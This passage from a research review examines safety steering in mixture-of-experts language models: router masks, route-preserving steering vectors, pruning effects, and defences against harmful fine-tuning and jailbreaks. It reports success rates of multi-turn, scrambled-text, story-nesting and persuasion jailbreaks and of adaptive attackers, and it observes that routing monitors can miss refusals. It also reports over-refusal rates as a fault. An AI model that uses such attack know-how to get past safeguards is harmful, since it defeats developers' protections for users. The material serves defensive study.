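A high rate of agreement between judges can also overstate how reliable their labels are. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), two judges agreed on 95% of labels for unsafe compliance. Most replies were safe, so the judges would often have agreed by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.67.

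Scoring errors matter most for transfer when they differ between contexts. If a scorer misses a share $m$ of refusals and wrongly labels a share $f$ of other replies as refusals, then

$$\text{measured change} = (1 - m - f) \times \text{true change}$$

Suppose steering raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points in both English and Hindi. If $m$ and $f$ are both 5% in English and both 20% in Hindi, the measured increase is 18 points in English but only 12 in Hindi, so steering seems to transfer poorly. *Single Canonical Prompts* reported that its judge agreed with a human rater on unsafe compliance with a kappa of 0.92 in English and 0.82 in Chinese, so the judge seems reliable in those languages. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that disagreement varied with the kind of harm, so researchers should check the scorer against human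 labels in every context.

### A table of contexts

A direct test of transfer could use five contexts: short requests in English, the same requests with an operator's system prompt, the same requests in Hindi, requests at the end of a long conversation, and tasks that use tools. Each harmful request would have a harmless counterpart. Researchers must keep all versions of a request in the same part of the data, whether that part is used for choosing experts, tuning or testing. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) divides its multilingual prompts this way, so that no prompt related to a test prompt enters training.

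In each context, the researchers would choose a list of experts and tune how many to include and how strongly to steer them. They would then freeze those settings and the scorer, and test every list in all five contexts. The results would form a five-by-five table, with a row for each discovery context and a column for each test context. The diagonal would show how well each list works on new requests from its own context.

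Each cell would report the change in refusals of harmful requests, minus the average change from perhaps 20 random lists of experts. Each random list would have the same number of experts in each layer as the chosen list, and its experts would be used about as often in the test context. Separate tables would show refusals of the matched harmless requests and scores on written tasks. To calculate the intervals, the researchers would resample both the random lists and whole families of related prompts, keeping each prompt's steered and unsteered results together. If steering changes a quarter of the results, about 600 independent prompts per context would give an interval of roughly 4 points either way, before allowing for variation among the random lists. Choosing experts again from a second sample in each context would show how much two rows differ by chance.

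Suppose switching off one list of experts lowers refusals by 20 points in the list's own context, and unsteered refusal rates are similar in every context. If experts have fixed roles, the drop should stay near 20 points in contexts where those experts run just as often, and shrink to about 10 points where they run half as often. Lists from different contexts should also produce similar rows.

If an expert's role depends on context, effects should be largest on the diagonal, where the test context matches the discovery context. They should shrink as the two contexts become less alike, even if the experts run just as often in both, and some might change sign.

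If the combination of experts matters, the effect should depend on which other experts run alongside the chosen ones. It could be strong in a distant context where the same combinations occur and weak in a similar context where they don't. The table alone may not distinguish this from the case where an expert's role depends on context, because combinations usually change with context. The researchers would also have to switch off the two halves of each list separately and then together to see whether the experts interact.

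Tseng and colleagues' pruning results give some reason to expect such interactions. Their method scores pairs of experts as well as individual ones, and at 40–50% pruning it beat REAP in every test on software repairs, by 2.8 points on average. But a pair's score reflects how large both experts' outputs are when they run together, so two experts could score highly even if their functions are unrelated.

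## Can a safety measure rest on particular experts?

A safety measure needs more than a good average on a test set. People who want a harmful answer can rephrase a request and try again, so the measure has to hold on inputs that nobody sampled. If it blocks 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 times will get through with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

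A safety measure also has to leave harmless requests unaffected, which are far more common than harmful ones. And it has to keep working when the model changes, because developers fine-tune, compress and speed up models after testing them.

There is a good case for basing a safety measure on experts. A developer can adjust the router's scores without retraining the model, and can undo the change by removing the adjustments. The same model could follow different policies for different customers. The measure doesn't need a single "refusal expert", as long as adjusting some group of experts reliably changes the model's behaviour. It also doesn't need to be perfect if the developer uses filters and ordinary safety training as well. A partial defence that takes minutes to prepare could be useful while a slower repair is under way.

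### A learned mask over the router's scores

The best support for this case comes from te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MASCing*. They recorded the router's scores for every expert, including those it didn't select, and trained a small separate network to predict the model's behaviour from them. They then searched for adjustments to the scores that would make this network predict the desired behaviour, with a penalty that pushed most adjustments towards zero. The result is a fixed mask, which changes the score of expert $i$ to

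$$z_i' = z_i + \alpha\,\sigma\,s_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the learned adjustment, $\sigma$ is the usual spread of scores in that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the overall strength. The mask acts only while the model reads the prompt. Training the small network took about five minutes on one GPU.

SteerMoE forces experts on or off, whereas this mask only makes small changes to the router's scores. In the earlier four-expert layer, with scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, adding 0.6 to expert 3 would let it displace expert 2. On a token where expert 3 trailed by two points, the same adjustment would not change the selection.

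The researchers tried three objectives on seven models with 14 to 80 billion parameters. They left out models that already behaved the same way on all of an objective's prompts, since these gave the small network nothing to compare. The last column gives the average rise in an unwanted behaviour, in percentage points:

| Objective | Models | Success before → after (%) | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
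| Stay safe in multi-turn jailbreaks | 7 | 52.5 → 83.9 | Harmless prompts refused: +3.3 |
| Take no position on political questions | 4 | 31.8 → 75.4 | Harmless non-political prompts declined: +2.5 |
| Answer adult-content requests | 4 | 52.6 → 82.0 | Other harmful requests answered: +2.7 |

Gains on the political questions ranged from 17 points on Mixtral to 64 on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The test questions were new, but they came from the same opinion surveys as the questions used to fit the mask, and the researchers asked them in the same five phrasings. The rise to 75.4% is therefore good evidence that the effect transfers to new survey questions, but it doesn't show that a model would stay neutral in a long argument about an election.

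Te Lintelo and colleagues gave the jailbreak defence a harder test. They fitted the mask using direct harmful requests that the model refused and human-written conversations in which it eventually gave a harmful answer. They then tested it on MultiBreak, a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks from a different source. Steering is rarely tested in longer conversations like these. SteerMoE averaged only 58.4% on the same benchmark.

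However, they tuned the mask's strength and sparsity on other MultiBreak conversations. In the tuning data, Qwen3 withstood 89.2% of the conversations with $\alpha$ at 1.75 but only 23.1% with $\alpha$ at 2, about half its rate without a mask. An operator couldn't safely assume that a strength chosen on one kind of conversation would suit another.

Another test used conversations unlike those in the fitting or tuning data. GPT-4.1 played an attacker that knew about the mask and adapted to the model's replies, with up to ten rounds in each of five attempts. Across three models, the attacker failed on 30.7% of 100 harmful objectives without the mask and 74.3% with it. This is the best evidence that the mask transfers, though the attacker still achieved about a quarter of its objectives.

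To check whether the choice of experts mattered, the researchers shuffled the masks, moving the same adjustments to other experts. For the jailbreak defence, the shuffled masks did worse than no mask on both models they checked. For political neutrality, shuffling the adjustments within each layer of Phi-3.5-MoE still raised neutral answers from 34.3% to 58.9%, compared with 78.1% for the original mask. So more than half of that gain did not depend on which experts in a layer received the adjustments. In Qwen3, the shuffled mask kept only about 12% of the gain.

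Even a small rise in wrong refusals matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak and the average results hold. Among a million requests, the defensive mask would stop about 314 more attacks and refuse about 33,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 105 wrong refusals for each extra attack stopped. An operator could reduce the number of wrong refusals by applying the mask only to suspicious conversations, but would then depend on whatever method detects them.

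The test of harmless requests was also fairly easy, because it used general reasoning questions that don't resemble attacks. The mask was trained by contrasting short, direct requests with long conversations, so it may partly respond to length or format. Testing it on harmless conversations of several turns, especially about sensitive subjects, would show whether it does. The three masks also lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks by almost 4 points, with the largest losses usually in following instructions.

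### Steering without changing the route

Developers can also steer a model by adding a vector $u$ to its internal representation of each token. For example, $u$ might point from false answers towards true ones. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RARE* that expert routing interferes with this. Adding $u$ changes the router's scores, so the token may go to different experts, which may not respond to $u$ as the usual ones would.

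RARE removes the part of $u$ that affects the router and adds only the remainder, $u_0$. With $W$ as the router's matrix, this remainder satisfies

$$W u_0 = 0$$

Suppose a token's vector has three numbers, and the router's scores depend only on the first two. Removing the part of a steering vector that affects the router turns $(0.8, 0.3, 0.5)$ into $(0, 0, 0.5)$. The scores stay the same, but each selected expert receives a changed input. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers and these models have at most 128 routed experts per layer, so plenty of directions remain for steering. The experts' altered outputs could still change routing in later layers. RARE therefore runs the model once without steering, stores the router inputs, and uses them to correct selected later layers.

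Zhang and colleagues built truthfulness vectors from 200 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and tested them on 200 others. Average multiple-choice accuracy across six models rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, while an established steering method raised it to 42.2%. The two methods also compute their vectors differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of preserving routes. The researchers isolated that benefit in a test of how much steering weakened refusals, and found that preserving the routes more than tripled the average effect.

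The effect spread beyond its target even when the routes stayed intact. In another test, the researchers tried to replace one fact in a model with a false alternative. Afterwards, the model preferred the false version in 96.3% of cases, up from 16.8%, but it preferred the correct answer about a neighbouring fact in only 22.9%, down from 85.0%. A different way of computing the vectors preserved 39.5% of the neighbouring facts and was almost as successful on the target. A safety measure with side effects on that scale would be hard to justify.

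These results also show that behaviour can change a great deal while routing barely changes, which limits expert-level measures. The researchers gave three models either a refusal or a compliant reply to the same harmful request, and compared the eight most-used experts in each layer. The two replies shared 7.2 to 7.9 of these experts on average, while refusals of different requests shared only 5.3 to 6.7. A monitor that tracked only which experts ran could easily miss the difference between refusing and complying.

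MASCing's success is compatible with this, because changing a route can alter behaviour even if differences in routing don't normally determine it. MASCing also uses the full set of scores, which may contain information missing from the list of selected experts.

### Do pruned models still refuse?

A safety measure has to keep working after later changes to the model, including pruning. There is far less direct evidence about refusals in expert-pruned models than about their maths and code. *SafeStart* (2026) reports that static compression of MoE models degrades safety, citing a 2026 study by Szentmiklossy and colleagues. Static compression can also include merging experts or storing weights in fewer bits, so this finding doesn't show how much harm pruning itself does.

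*SafeStart* mainly studies a reversible reduction, in which the serving software runs fewer experts per token to save time. Its main test keeps two-thirds of the usual number, rounded up, so a model that normally selects eight experts would use six. The aim is to restore the original model's refusals inside the serving software, rather than to make the model refuse more than before.

Pruning plausibly weakens refusals, but this is an inference from how the methods score experts. A calibration set of programming exercises may contain no harmful requests and no refusals, in which case an expert that runs mainly on refusals would score at or near zero under a rule that adds up its uses. Pruned models often lose abilities that the calibration text doesn't cover, and refusing might be one of them.

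The inference depends on refusals having specialised experts. If refusals use mostly the same experts as ordinary answers on the same topic, as Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests, even calibration text without harmful requests could protect some of those experts from pruning. Pruning also leaves attention and any shared experts in place, and it might damage a model's ability to give harmful answers as well as its ability to refuse.

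*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) pruned individual weights rather than experts, using either harmful or general-purpose instructions as calibration text, then measured compliance with a separate set of harmful instructions. Researchers could run a similar experiment on experts by replacing a small share of the calibration text with harmful requests and refusals, while keeping the method, pruning ratio and amount of text fixed. They should test the pruned model on harm topics absent from the calibration text. They should also test it on harmless requests that sound dangerous, in case it has merely become more cautious.

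### Holding routing steady during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change how a model routes harmful requests even when the training data are harmless. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, trained three models on 5,500 ordinary instruction examples and measured this drift. If $p_i$ is the router's original probability for expert $i$ at the last token of a request, and $q_i$ is the new probability, the drift in a layer is

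$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Drift is zero if routing hasn't changed. It rose during training, and so did the share of unsafe replies. The two were strongly correlated, but quantities that both rise during training tend to correlate whether or not one causes the other.

Kim and colleagues tested the link more directly with SafeMoE, which periodically interrupts fine-tuning to reduce $D$ on 100 harmful instructions. It doesn't need a list of safety experts, because it tries to preserve the router's probabilities for all of them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 5,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies on two sets of requests from outside the 100 instructions:

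| Model | Test set | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | JailbreakBench | 0 | 62.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMoE | HEx-PHI | 0.3 | 79.7 | 6.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | JailbreakBench | 3.0 | 49.0 | 0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | HEx-PHI | 8.7 | 33.0 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | JailbreakBench | 0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | HEx-PHI | 5.7 | 83.0 | 3.3 |

Preserving routing on a small sample clearly helped on new requests, and accuracy on the summaries was at most one point lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. In five larger models trained on 500 purely harmful examples, it similarly reduced unsafe replies from 67–84% to 2–8%. The protection was weaker when the researchers trained OLMoE to write database queries, and 17% of replies remained unsafe.

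These are mostly direct requests, and the main measures are harmfulness and task accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks or needless refusals. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from routing itself, because keeping the router's probabilities steady may also keep its input vectors close to their original values, which would preserve other information the model uses to refuse.

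SafeMoE preserves the original model's safety but isn't designed to improve it. In a separate comparison on OLMoE, *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that SafeMoE raised the share of harmless replies to three styles of jailbreak by only 6 to 8 percentage points.

### Repairing experts instead of avoiding them

Liang and colleagues suspected that ordinary safety training can teach an MoE model's router to send harmful requests to experts that already behave safely, leaving the other experts unchanged. To test this, they trained all of OLMoE's parameters for safety, then forced the trained model to process jailbreak prompts using the original model's routes. The share of harmless replies fell from almost 100% to between 54% and 61%.

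Their own method, RASA, is meant to prevent the shortcut. It pairs each plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that succeeds, and finds the experts that run more often on the jailbreak version. It trains those experts to refuse while the router stays fixed. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat the jailbreak version more like the plain one. RASA alternates these two steps and chooses the experts again for each batch of training data.

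RASA's share of harmless replies fell only to 94–96% when the original routes were restored. This supports the claim that its safety depends less on altered routes. The test favours RASA somewhat, because RASA trained its experts under fixed routing, while ordinary training changed the experts and router together.

The researchers also undid the training of the selected experts, which reduced the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%. Doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. They take this as proof that the selected experts are necessary, but these were the experts that RASA had trained, so undoing that training was bound to remove most of its effect. A fairer comparison is to train randomly chosen experts from the start. Liang and colleagues report that this damaged general ability and increased needless refusals, which suggests that the selection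 helps limit side effects.

RASA's tests outside the training prompts separate new topics from new styles of jailbreak. The researchers trained OLMoE on requests from AdvBench and tested it on different harmful requests from StrongREJECT. The styles were scrambled text, nested stories and persuasive rewriting. The table gives the percentage of harmless replies:

| Trained on | Scrambled text | Nested stories | Persuasion |
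|---|---|---|---|
| No RASA training | 22 | 25 | 20 |
| Scrambled text | 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Nested stories | 44 | 99 | 22 |
| Persuasion | 55 | 54 | 96 |
| All three | 99 | 97 | 87 |

RASA carried over very well to new harmful requests in a style used in training, but much less well to new styles. Training on scrambled text gave almost no protection against the other two styles. All three test styles were in the full training mixture, so these results can't support Liang and colleagues' claim that training on the mixture generalises to new attack strategies.

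Longer conversations were harder to defend against. A version of RASA trained on a dataset of human-written jailbreak conversations raised the share of harmless replies on that dataset from 18% to 68% in OLMoE and from 6% to 76% in Qwen3. The ordinary version of RASA reached only 20% harmless replies in OLMoE against a group of AI agents that adapted their attack as they went. Training on conversations from the same attack system raised this to between 45% and 55%.

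The protection also made both models refuse more harmless requests that sound sensitive. After training on all three styles, Qwen3 refused 24% of these requests, up from 5%, and OLMoE refused 24%, up from 17%. Ordinary safety training of all Qwen3's parameters led to much higher refusal rates, between 50% and 97%, but refusing about a quarter of such requests would still be a serious fault in a deployed assistant.

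The lists of experts help explain the uneven transfer. Between any two jailbreak styles, the lists had a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 to 0.38, so lists of equal length would share about half their experts. Random lists would share about 13%. Some experts therefore matter across styles, but protecting only those found with one style would leave many that matter for other styles unprotected.

Results for the two training methods also differ on where in OLMoE to intervene. RASA drew 86–96% of its experts from the first four layers, while Kim and colleagues found that drift was greatest in the upper layers and that SafeMoE worked better there. The methods measure different things, but the location also depends on how researchers average the data. When Liang and colleagues averaged expert use over all batches before making the list, the chosen experts were spread almost evenly across the model's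 16 layers. RASA can work despite this because it keeps updating its list during training, but a developer who wanted to guard a fixed list would have to choose which version to trust.
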